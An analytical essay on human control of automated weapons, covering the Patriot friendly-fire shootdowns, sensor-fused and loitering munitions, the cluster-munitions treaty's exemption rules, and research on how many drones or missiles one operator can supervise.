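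The interceptor carried its own radar seeker for the last part of the flight. Hawley believes the seeker searched for the missile, found nothing, and locked onto a nearby F/A-18. Scharre mentions this only as a possibility and writes that the real reason is still unknown. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy, was flying back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. Two Patriot missiles hit the jet, according to The Register (2004).

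The tactical director could have stopped this by checking the mode before giving the order. An Army board also concluded that the director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and it recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He does not say how many seconds were available, but he notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask a higher command for permission.

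The safeguard helped cause the second shootdown. Commanders had added a human decision, but they attached it to a command that sounded like preparation and worked as an order to fire. A person was in control in the sense that nothing would have happened without the order, but that person did not know what the order would do.

### Eleven shots and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Its crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one. But during the 30 days in which those nine missiles came, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators who trusted the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to skies crowded with friendly aircraft.

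Patriot made only eleven engagements in the whole war, and two of them, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Measured against all 41,000 flights, the error rate was about one in 20,000. The first figure is more useful to a crew because they have to decide after an alarm has appeared, when the thousands of flights that passed without trouble are no longer relevant. When real attacks are rare, a large share of alarms can be false even if the error rate per aircraft is low.

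The Board also found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, and that exercises had shown this before the war. It was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper repair. Air-defence systems shared much less data than planners assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". These failures of equipment and organisation would have hurt even a crew that doubted the computer, because a sceptical operator still needs another source of information to check it against.

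### How the automatic mode became normal

Hawley emphasizes the people involved more. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where little else was flying and commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets. Early studies, including Hawley's, found that its software handled ambiguous cases badly, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode.

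From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to take part in every step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. There were anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, and the Army came out of the war confident in the system. It then cut operators' training and put less experienced crews at the controls. Hawley had warned about over-reliance in a 1992 paper. After the 2003 incidents, a senior specialist on the investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

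Hawley may be inclined to find his warning confirmed because it was ignored, but the British inquiry and the Board both criticised the same trust in the software, which is consistent with automation bias. His most useful claim is that a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode. The Army had drilled its operators in fixed procedures, which prepared them badly for a case that did not fit. An Army general described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

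Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue more broadly in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), their study of air-defence systems, that as militaries automated one function after another, the operator's part in decisions to use force shrank, although no state had openly decided that it should. Patriot's history fits this argument well, with the qualification that the Army did choose to use the automatic mode and to shorten training. But it seems never to have decided, or even asked, how much judgement these choices would leave to the operator. American rules had long required "positive human control" of such systems, but in Hawley's experience officials considered this requirement met if somebody was sitting at the console.

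Bode and Watts support their argument with a catalogue of automated features and case studies of shootdowns, including those of Malaysia Airlines flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 in 2020. Such disasters are good evidence of how control fails but give little indication of how often, because people rarely write case studies of operators who looked again and held fire.

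### Mistakes without an automatic shot

Defenders of automation reply that people also shoot down the wrong aircraft. The usual example is USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser that destroyed Iran Air flight 655 on 3 July 1988 while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people aboard the aircraft. The Navy's investigation found that the Aegis computer had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and sending a civilian code. Crew members reported that it was descending and called it an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the captain ordered the shot.

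The airliner's height was a measurement, and more trust in it might have saved the airliner. The computer labeled the Tornado an "anti-radiation missile" by inference from its flight path and a missing signal, and the aircraft might have been saved if the crew had trusted that label less. Crews need to know which of the computer's outputs are measurements and which are guesses, because general advice to trust it more, or to trust it less, is not much help.

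On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18 and missed. Navy investigators faulted the captain's decision to engage, as well as training and the ship's identification equipment. The incident closely resembles the Tornado shootdown two decades earlier. Both cruiser incidents show that an approval step can fail badly even when a senior officer makes the decision. They are not clean tests of how people perform without automation, because both crews were working from a picture that Aegis had assembled.

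The 2026 war with Iran has produced friendly-fire cases that, as far as anyone has established, involved less automation. On 2 March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members survived. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery on the ground. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. Air Data News cites reports that a single F/A-18 fired three missiles.

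*Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that three Iranian pilots later said on state television that they had flown a raid on a US base in Kuwait, and that the raid caused the confusion. The claim comes from one side in a war, and the pilots' faces were hidden.

On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that the US military's preliminary assessment is "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. *Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft* (Abraham, 2026) counts four American fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in the war. Central Command has not attributed any of the four losses to automated targeting. If the early reports are correct, they are evidence that people make this kind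 of mistake without an autonomous weapon, and one person may have made it three times in a row in the Kuwaiti case.

### When the same fault repeats

Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's autonomy policy before joining CNAS, accepts that people err, but his argument is about how far an error can spread before someone stops it. He calls this a weapon's damage potential, which depends on what the weapon carries, how fast it attacks, how far it reaches and how long people take to intervene. Identical weapons run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them.

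A simple calculation shows how these factors multiply. Let U be the number of units with the fault, S the seconds until people halt them, and I the seconds between one unit's shots. The number of wrong engagements is

W = U × S / I

Ten units that each fire every 20 seconds, halted after two minutes, make 10 × 120 / 20 = 60 wrong engagements. The table changes one thing at a time. (All the figures are invented except the 60 units, which is roughly the number of Patriot fire units in Iraq.)

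| Situation | Calculation | Wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Ten units, halted after two minutes | 10 × 120 / 20 | 60 |
| The halt comes after 40 seconds | 10 × 40 / 20 | 20 |
| Only one unit is in automatic mode | 1 × 120 / 20 | 6 |
| Each unit has two missiles ready to fire | 10 × 2 | 20 |
| Sixty units have the fault | 60 × 120 / 20 | 360 |

The time to stop is the hardest of these to predict. On a radar screen, a friendly jet that vanishes after a hit may look just like a successful intercept. The people who would notice the loss are those waiting for the jet to land, and they may be at another base, under another command. A battery with poor communications, like the one that shot down the Tornado, could be slow to hear from them.

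These totals are upper limits, because they assume there are enough wrong targets to fire at. The Iraq war saw 41,000 flights in 30 days, or about 57 takeoffs an hour. If each flight lasted three hours, some 170 aircraft were in the air at once across the whole region, so 60 wrong engagements would have meant firing at a third of them in two minutes. The fault that killed the Tornado's crew could hardly have caused that many, because it required an aircraft's IFF set to fail while the aircraft was descending towards a radar. A fault that affects more ordinary traffic can do more damage. If a wrong IFF code were loaded into every battery, for example, every friendly aircraft in range might fail the check.

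Scharre compares a person who approves each shot to a circuit breaker, because one failure then no longer leads straight to the next. He adds that people are varied, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. He credits the Patriot operators with keeping the 2003 errors from becoming something much larger. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. False alarms that could lead to a mistaken shot were rare, so even an unattended system might have made only a few more errors. Human variety also protects against repeated errors only if training preserves enough of it, and the Patriot crews had the same drills and the same instruction to trust the software. Ten such crews looking at the same wrong symbol might well have made the same choice.

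### Safe zones, training and modes

Scharre accepts, up to a point, the objection that militaries can reduce these risks without giving up automation. But he borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident", which holds that in a system with many parts that affect one another quickly, some combination of small failures will eventually get through. The standby order before the F/A-18 shootdown, for example, was a fix that created a new combination of failures. Even a weapon that wrongly attacks a friendly aircraft only once in 10,000 encounters would do so 200 times over two million encounters.

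Safe zones have the best record. The land version of Phalanx has automatic no-fire zones around friendly aircraft and an operator who, by Scharre's account, confirms each target before the gun fires. The lack of reported civilian harm supports this double check, though the gun has a short range and usually guards a base whose air traffic the crew know. At the ICRC's 2016 meeting, a speaker said that Israel's Iron Dome had at times misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors for aircraft near Patriot units. However, the Tornado had been following the published speed and height procedures for its return, and whoever wrote them had not considered where the Patriots were. A corridor's safety depends on coordination between the people who draw it and the crews who might fire into it.

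The evidence for training is mixed. Since 2003 the Army has taught Patriot crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications, and has included incidents like those in Iraq in their exercises. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses had not become much longer and that soldiers still moved on before they became really proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made the same kind of errors as in 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

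Militaries can make dangerous work safer. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a strict programme of design checks and inspections called SUBSAFE. By 2003, it had lost no submarines certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that the model would transfer easily to autonomous weapons. One difference is that submarine inspectors don't face an enemy trying to hide a hull's defects from them.

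Restricting the modes works most directly, but it also sacrifices the most defensive capability. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers approved the specific shot. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion. Hawley thinks the rule effectively took the system out of the fight, and that the Army was lucky because no more ballistic missiles came.

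## Munitions that choose their own targets after launch

A Patriot crew can hold fire while someone at headquarters identifies an aircraft, but that is no longer possible once a torpedo is in the water or a bomb's warheads are scanning the ground. Since 1943, armed forces have used munitions that choose their own targets after launch, mostly without controversy, and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite this history. How well it supports their case depends on what triggers each weapon and on how far and how long the weapon searches.

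| Weapon | Target profile | Search area | Length of search | Most targets it can hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fido torpedo | Noise of a submarine | Water around the drop point | About ten minutes | One |
| CAPTOR mine | Noise of a submarine | Water around its anchor | As long as the mine stays active | One |
| Harpy NG | Signal of an air-defence radar | An area that the user marks out | Up to nine hours | One |
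| CBU-105 bomb | Heat and shape of a vehicle | About 150 by 370 m | Seconds | 40 |
| Brimstone missile, indirect mode | Radar image of a vehicle | A box that the user sets | Seconds | One per missile |

### A torpedo, and a mine that releases one

The American Mk 24 torpedo, nicknamed Fido, went into combat in May 1943. According to CNAS, underwater microphones around its middle picked up the noise of a German submarine, and the torpedo steered towards the sound. Aircrews usually dropped it just after a submarine had dived. They knew roughly where the submarine was, and that little else nearby was likely to make the same noise. If an Allied submarine was close by, they could not call the torpedo back.

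CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", is a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979. It holds a torpedo in a capsule anchored in deep water. Its sonar points upwards and listens for submarines, filtering out surface ships. When a sound matches that of a hostile submarine, the capsule releases the torpedo, which homes in on the target. By then the crew that laid the mine may be on the other side of the ocean. They know where the minefield is and which sounds will trigger it, but not which submarine will set it off or when.

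CNAS rates the risk of a wrong attack as extremely low, more because of where the weapon is used than because of its sonar. There are no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines know where the minefields are and stay away. The risk would be much higher if the same mechanism were set to react to ships in a busy harbour.

### The Harpy over a silent radar

A radar crew that fears attack can switch off its radar, leaving a missile no signal to home on. The Harpy drone counters this by circling over an area chosen by its user and waiting for the radar signals the user has specified. Kayser and Pletsch point out that an autonomous weapon can strike such a radar as soon as it comes back on. The Harpy does this by diving into the antenna. A newer version, the Harpy NG, can stay in the air for nine hours without anyone monitoring it, according to a description quoted in Jensen's *Autonomy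 and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020).

At launch, the user knows the boundaries of the area and the types of radar that will trigger an attack, but not which radar the weapon will hit or what will be near that radar six hours into the flight. By then, an army could have moved a mobile radar beside a hospital. A radar's signal also identifies its model but not its owner, which matters in a war where both sides use the same Soviet-built equipment.

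The commander must judge in advance every strike that could happen over the nine hours. When munitions are sent against radars as part of a larger raid on an air-defence system, the ICRC makes one concession by letting the commander judge each strike's military value in light of the whole raid. The commander must still count the expected harm to civilians in full.

### Forty warheads in one bomb

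The CBU-105, an American bomb steered by a tail kit, releases ten canisters above a group of vehicles. According to *Lockheed Martin WCMD (Wind Corrected Munitions Dispenser)*, a reference page on the tail kit, each canister descends under a parachute to a set height, where a small rocket pushes it back up and spins it. The spin throws four disc-shaped warheads, called skeets, outwards.

Each skeet scans the ground as it falls. A laser detects a vehicle's shape and an infrared sensor detects its heat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If both match a vehicle, the skeet explodes and drives a slug of copper down through the vehicle's roof. If it finds no match, it explodes at a preset time.

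The aircrew know where someone saw vehicles and roughly how far the bomb's skeets will spread. They don't know which vehicles the skeets will hit, or how many, because two skeets may strike the same one. Once they release the bomb, they can't change anything. Heat and shape are good cues for finding a tank, but a truck with a warm engine is also hot and about the right size.

CNAS reports that the bomb had a devastating effect in Iraq in 2003. Its record in Yemen is much worse. Human Rights Watch (2016) found that the Saudi-led coalition used it in at least six airstrikes. One, on the port of Hodeida, injured a woman and two children in their homes. The organisation documented no damaged or destroyed armoured vehicles at any of the sites. After at least three attacks, canisters lay on the ground with skeets still attached, although the weapon's claimed reliability was better than 99 per cent.

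This evidence does not show whether the sensors identified something as a tank or the skeets exploded on their timers. The more basic problem with the Hodeida strike is that a small search area protects civilians only if the crew puts it in the right place.

### A Brimstone salvo

Brimstone is a British anti-tank missile, about 1.8 m long, that an aircraft can carry by the dozen. Think Defence's *Brimstone is a potent and precision-guided anti-armour missile that arms RAF Typhoons* quotes the RAF's description of two ways to fire the missile. In direct mode, the pilot picks a target through a sight. In indirect mode, the pilot fires at vehicles that are out of view.

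Slides from a briefing to the Precision Strike Association (2006), an American defence-industry group, list what people enter before an indirect shot: a target position, the points where the missile should start and stop searching, a self-destruct setting and an attack mode. After the start point, the missile's radar sweeps the ground and software checks the images for vehicles inside the permitted area, which CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls the "kill box". The missile is supersonic, so it crosses a box 5 km long in under 15 seconds.

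Missiles fired in a salvo must avoid all hitting the same tank. They can spread out over a wide area or fly one behind another along a column of vehicles. According to Army Technology, software on board makes double hits less likely, and the launching aircraft can also set one missile to hit the first valid vehicle it meets, another to hit the second, and so on.

Al Defaiya's *MBDA's Brimstone Missile Destroys Multiple Attack Craft* (2013) gives the manufacturer's account of a trial at sea on 29 May 2013. With one press of a button, the crew fired three missiles in under a second at five boats. Nobody had designated individual boats as targets. If each missile selected a different boat, there were ten possible sets of three, and the operator could not know which set the missiles would select. That is tolerable when all five boats are hostile. If one were a fishing boat, six of the ten sets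 would include it, assuming the missiles could not distinguish it from the others.

MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2023) also lists laser guidance, in which someone keeps a laser beam on the target. The missile combines laser and radar against fast targets in cluttered surroundings, so it relies partly on a person to pick out the target there. Brimstone began as a Cold War weapon against massed armour, according to the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone*, and the laser was added later. Software would have found a column of Soviet tanks far more easily than one pickup truck in a town.

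### Chosen targets and found targets

The crew that launched a Fido torpedo chose the submarine it homed on. With CAPTOR or the Harpy, nobody has chosen a particular target when the weapon goes into action. The ICRC accepts this distinction and does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it can lock onto a target that someone has already defined.

Under American policy, the CBU-105 is semi-autonomous because a person selects the group of vehicles it attacks. The ICRC lists sensor-fused munitions, such as the CBU-105, among autonomous weapons because no person selects the vehicle that each warhead hits. Both descriptions are accurate, and they differ only on whether a person must select each vehicle or just the group. Brimstone's category depends on its firing mode.

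As with the scattered tanks, a target that someone has chosen can also turn into one that the weapon has to find. The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s was built around this problem. The crew fired it towards a known ship. If the ship was no longer there, the missile searched the whole area that the ship could have reached. For a ship of speed v and a flight of time t, that area is

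A = π × (v × t)²

A ship at 30 knots covers 4.6 km in five minutes, which gives a search area of 67 square km. In half an hour it covers 28 km, and the area grows to about 2,400 square km, which may well contain other ships. The crew chose one ship in both cases, but after half an hour their choice is a much less reliable guide to what the missile will hit.

One way to sort these weapons is to ask what each would hit if its intended target had gone. If it would hit nothing, a person chose the target. If it would hit anything else that fits the target profile, then the profile and the search area mostly determine what gets hit. Even Fido does not fully pass this test, since it would have followed any similar noise.

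### Control by confinement

When nobody can supervise a search, people control it by confining it. Suppose that a weapon searches 5 square km of farmland for armoured vehicles. Each square kilometre holds four civilian trucks, and each truck has a 5 per cent chance of matching the profile by mistake. (These numbers are invented.) Let A be the area, D the number of trucks per square kilometre and p the chance of a false match. The expected number of wrong attacks is

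E = A × D × p = 5 × 4 × 0.05 = 1

If a weapon has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking each truck for a target, scans 20 trucks once each and has a warhead for every match, it will wrongly attack one truck on average. The actual number may be higher or lower. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 trucks escape is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one wrong attack is 64 per cent.

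Time matters because traffic keeps coming. If r trucks drive into the area each minute and the search lasts T minutes, then

E = p × (A × D + r × T)

The table uses two arriving trucks a minute for the longer searches.

| Search | Trucks scanned | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.056 square km (one CBU-105), seconds | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 1 square km, one pass | 4 | 0.2 |
| 5 square km, one pass | 20 | 1 |
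| 5 square km, 30 minutes | 80 | 4 |
| 5 square km, nine hours | 1,100 | 55 |
| 160 square km, one pass | 640 | 32 |

The area in the bottom row is that of LOCAAS, a small munition the United States developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles (160 square km). It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it. According to CNAS, they feared unintended attacks, particularly if the search covered a larger area or lasted longer. A data link would have let someone check the target, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something to attack.

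A Harpy can search for nine hours with little risk of attacking trucks by mistake, because it looks for radar signals and trucks do not emit them. If its chance of mistaking a truck for a target is one in 10,000, it would make an expected 0.11 wrong attacks among 1,100 trucks, compared with 55 if the chance were one in 20. A narrow target profile can therefore offset the added risk of a long search. An empty search area also reduces that risk, which is why the CAPTOR mine is safe in the deep ocean.

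The calculation's weakest assumption is that errors are independent from one truck to the next. Most trucks might never match the target profile, while one common local model matches it every time. The average over all trucks could still be 5 per cent, but a convoy of twenty trucks of that model would lead to twenty wrong attacks. A tester who knew only the average could not predict this.

Users can also lower D by ordering civilians out, though they still have a duty to check their targets after giving a warning. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, objects that people still in a cleared zone may have to show they are not targets, when the attacker should have to show that they are. Its 2019 paper is mainly about weapons aimed at people, but a farmer who drives back to feed animals would be in much the same position.

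### A treaty that counts warheads

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) is one of the few laws that put numbers on weapons of this type. It bans bombs, shells and rockets that scatter small explosive submunitions, because these hit wide areas and leave unexploded pieces behind. Article 2(2)(c) leaves out of the ban any munition that has all five of these features:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
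- each submunition weighs more than 4 kg;
- each submunition is "designed to detect and engage a single target object";
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The limit of nine caps the number of strikes from one container, however badly the sensors work. The minimum weight rules out the tiny bomblets that a shell or bomb can scatter by the hundred. A self-destruction mechanism is separate from the main fuze and automatically blows up the submunition if that fuze has not. If this also fails, self-deactivation permanently disables the submunition when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out.

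The CBU-105 nominally has the last three features but lacks the others. It carries 40 skeets weighing 3.4 kg each, according to the Open Source Munitions Portal. A shell with two heavier warheads and similar sensors could be legal. Riordan, in an introductory note also called *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, writes that the exception is plainly for advanced weapons that sense and destroy armoured vehicles.

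The sensing rule is unusual because it requires a warhead to select its own target in order to stay legal. An ordinary bomblet explodes regardless of what is beneath it, so the negotiators saw a warhead that looks for one object as an improvement. This precedent is awkward for anyone who thinks machine selection is always the danger, and it suggests that states can accept such selection if they limit how much damage it can do.

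The article does not require the "single target object" to be military, so a bus qualifies. Legal commentators cited by the ICRC read "object" as referring to vehicles and equipment, not people. The article also sets no limit on search area, search time or false matches. Its limit on the number of warheads applies to each munition, not the whole attack, so a battery that fires ten shells with nine warheads each has 90 in the air. The treaty does not cover a salvo of a dozen Brimstones, because each is a separate 50 kg missile.

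During the negotiations, some states wanted a reliability standard instead, such as a failure rate below 1 per cent. Riordan reports that supporters of a ban replied that test-range results seldom hold up in war, where submunitions catch in trees or land on soft soil. The treaty therefore takes no account of failure rates. The United States never joined, but it adopted the 1 per cent standard, and the CBU-105 met it. The skeets that workers found on a quarry track in Yemen are good evidence for the treaty's approach. Anyone can count and weigh warheads before a war, but a failure rate becomes clear only afterwards. The treaty's reach is limited, though, because several major military powers stayed out and Lithuania withdrew in 2025.

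### Does existing practice defeat a ban?

Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, wrote the CNAS paper partly to defend these weapons. He argues that the American military has used them for eighty years and found them effective, reliable and safe. If someone had to be able to stop every attack at every stage, one CBU-105 would need 40 operators, each watching one skeet for a few seconds. Commanders might then go back to unguided bombs. In the Second World War, half of the American bombs that fell on Germany landed more than 3,300 feet from their aim point. A circle of that radius covers about 3.2 square km, nearly 60 times the area that a CBU-105 searches.

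States at the Geneva talks have not agreed that the law requires a person to select each target. Jensen, a law professor, thinks the law requires only a certain analysis, which machines may one day do as well as people or better. On this view, a ban on autonomy is incoherent because it would either outlaw weapons that armies have used lawfully for decades or need so many exceptions that little of it would remain.

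This argument works well against a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets, but most serious proposals are narrower. The ICRC's proposed treaty would still allow predictable weapons that attack military objects, subject to limits, including on the number of strikes. Kayser and Pletsch likewise worry less about narrow target profiles, such as an air-defence radar's signal, than about broad ones such as weight, which many harmless things can match. Such rules might allow the Harpy and a carefully used CBU-105, with restrictions, and would not be incoherent for doing so.

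The eighty years of experience also provide less evidence than they seem to. Much of that experience comes from weapons like Fido, which homed on a target that a person had picked. Among the weapons that search, the Tomahawk version never saw combat, LOCAAS never entered service, and CAPTOR was meant for a war with the Soviet Union that never happened. The American search weapons therefore have a small combat record, which includes Yemen. The comparison with wartime bombing is fair but limited, because a commander today can often aim a laser-guided bomb at one vehicle instead.

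In the CNAS paper, Work asks commanders to keep weapons within authorised limits of space and time, and praises the Pentagon for dropping LOCAAS. He therefore accepts limits on searches, and the disagreement is about who should set them. The Pentagon dropped LOCAAS as a matter of policy and can bring it back by changing that policy, which a treaty would make harder.

Those who rely on narrow target profiles and short searches still have to specify how narrow and how short. A one-hour limit alone would rule out the Harpy but permit a ten-second search over a crowded market, so limits on the profile, the area and the time have to work together. The chance of a false match also depends on local vehicles and enemy decoys that nobody can fully know in advance. A cap on the number of strikes is cruder, but it remains effective even if everyone misjudges that chance. The ICRC also wants a weapon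 that nobody can supervise to destroy or disable itself. It cites precedents going back to 1907, when states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once the user loses control of them.

The defence that these weapons have narrow target profiles is hardest to sustain for newer models. The Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, has a camera as well as a radar detector. According to Kayser and Pletsch, a person watching the video currently approves each attack, but the manufacturer also advertises a fully autonomous mode, and it is unclear what that mode would do. A user can describe a radar signal in one line, but the things a camera might pick out are much harder to list, especially if the software has learned them from pictures. A search time that is acceptable for the radar detector could also be reckless for the camera.

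## One person supervising many missiles, drones or targets

The person who approves a Mini Harpy's attacks watches video from one drone. Armed forces would like that person to direct ten drones, or a hundred, because drone crews are large. According to Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), one small attack drone in the Ukraine war typically needs three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides on the strike. The Pentagon has set up organisations to buy drones in large numbers, but it could hardly staff thousands of them this way.

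### The fan-out estimate

Roboticists use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can do useful work without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with it when it does need attention. The estimate is

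FO = NT / IT + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 60 / 10 + 1 = 7 drones (the fan-out). While the first drone flies alone, the operator can give six others 10 seconds each before the first needs attention again.

An operator can handle seven drones without making any of them wait only if they ask for help one at a time, in perfect rotation, which keeps the operator busy every second. If all seven call at once, the last waits a minute. If they call at random, a standard queueing model with the same average times gives a wait of about 16 seconds per call. The wait matters little if the drone is photographing a road. But if it has found a truck moving at 50 km/h and needs permission to attack, the truck travels about 220 m in the meantime and may be among houses by the time the operator looks.

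Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add the waiting time, WT, to the formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

An average wait of 10 seconds reduces the number of drones from seven to four, and an average wait of 20 seconds reduces it to three. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another drone or has not noticed that it needs help.

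Cummings and Mitchell measured both in a simulation. Twelve people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four drones that were attacking air defences. Three people used each of the four versions of the planning software. The simplest version showed a table of times. The most automated one armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

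Failure to notice caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. In the harder sessions, waiting reduced the estimated fan-out by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the software. The same reductions would cut the seven drones in the example to between two and four. Estimated fan-out fell by 36 per cent even for operators who only had to veto, because they still had to notice when a plan had gone wrong. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

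The worst results came from a version that highlighted busy periods in the schedule and recommended ways to spread out the work. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

Other research also suggests that the simple formula overestimates how many robots one person can run. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, found that people stepped in well before a simulated robot got stuck, because they foresaw trouble or did not trust the robot to cope. Interaction time also tends to grow as robots are added, since the operator has to check more of them and recall what each one was doing. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. The larger the gap, the fewer robots the person can run.

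These formulas calculate how many machines an operator can keep working, but none of them indicates whether ten seconds is long enough to judge a target. An operator who approves everything at a glance has a very short interaction time and therefore a high fan-out.

### Redirecting Tomahawk missiles

The US Navy faced this problem with the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that people can redirect in flight and that can circle until a target appears, such as a mobile air-defence launcher that has just switched on its radar. Earlier Tomahawks did not need an operator after launch. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain point out that the new missile added a layer of human control, and that the Navy foresaw up to 128 missiles in a single strike.

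Mary Cummings tested how many of these missiles one person could handle. In a two-screen simulation with 8, 12 or 16 missiles in the air, 42 US Navy personnel reassigned missiles to urgent targets while also doing secondary tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they handle 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

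If each operator supervised 12 missiles, a strike with 128 missiles would need 11 operators, who would also have to avoid sending two missiles to the same target. The true limit could be as high as 15 missiles per operator, since the experiment tested nothing between 12 and 16. The limit also depends on the missiles flying themselves. Operators in the experiment chose new targets for a few missiles at a time rather than judging 12 attacks at once.

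The experiment also supported a rule of thumb that performance drops once a person is busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the fan-out example, each drone takes up ten seconds of the operator's time in every 70. Four drones keep the operator busy 57 per cent of the time and five 71 per cent, so this rule also suggests a limit of about four drones instead of seven.

Cummings and Guerlain tested separately for automation bias with 64 engineering students at the University of Virginia. Each student got a printed table of missiles and targets and had to choose which missile to divert to a new target. In one of two trials, the table also had circles showing a computer's rating of how well each missile suited the job. Half of the students had intelligence information that the computer's method could not take into account, which made its top recommendation wrong.

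The students decided faster with the recommendations but were not significantly more accurate overall. They made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong, although they had the information they needed to reject it. The test was small and done on paper, with students rather than missile crews. Resnick Samotin (2026), who ran an experiment on automation bias with 236 cadets at the West Point military academy, still describes the evidence on how militaries actually use AI as limited. But the students' mistakes resemble those of the Patriot crews, who had far more at stake.

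Cummings and Guerlain responded by dividing the task between the computer and the operator. In the next prototype, the computer would still list which missiles could do the job, since this requires a laborious search through fuel levels and warheads that follows fixed rules. It would no longer recommend one, because the best choice might depend on something only the operator knew. Selection would be somewhat slower, but the operator would have to think about the choice.

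### A hundred robots in a mock town

A much larger figure comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In November 2021 a team brought a swarm of small drones and ground robots to a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base, where one person at a time usually commanded it. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

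The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the swarm. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan made up of tactics, such as searching the outside of a building. The commander started each phase of the plan, ordered extra tactics, and sent vehicles to places where the swarm had found something. Software usually chose which vehicles would go, planned their routes, steered them around obstacles and brought drones back when their batteries ran low.

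The vehicles found their "targets" by reading printed tags, similar to QR codes, on walls and boxes. The tags represented things such as civilians, enemies and bombs, and the software looked up each tag's number and triggered the required response. The "attacks" were Bluetooth signals. A commander could send vehicles against a particular tag, but never had to work out whether a blurred figure was a soldier or a farmer. Adams and colleagues accept that real image recognition would make false identifications, which might increase the commander's workload.

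In the main shifts with one commander, from 14 to 17 November, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real vehicles. Simulated vehicles brought the total above 100, and once above 200. The largest deployment of real vehicles, on 18 November, had two commanders, who divided the team's half of the town between them.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. Only 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 estimates counted as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. They could not measure visual workload, probably the most important part for someone watching a swarm, because an eye tracker would not fit with the headset. Instead, they used average values from a model of a person supervising one large drone. Both commanders had helped build the system and worked on the project for four years, so a newly trained soldier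 would probably find commanding the swarm harder.

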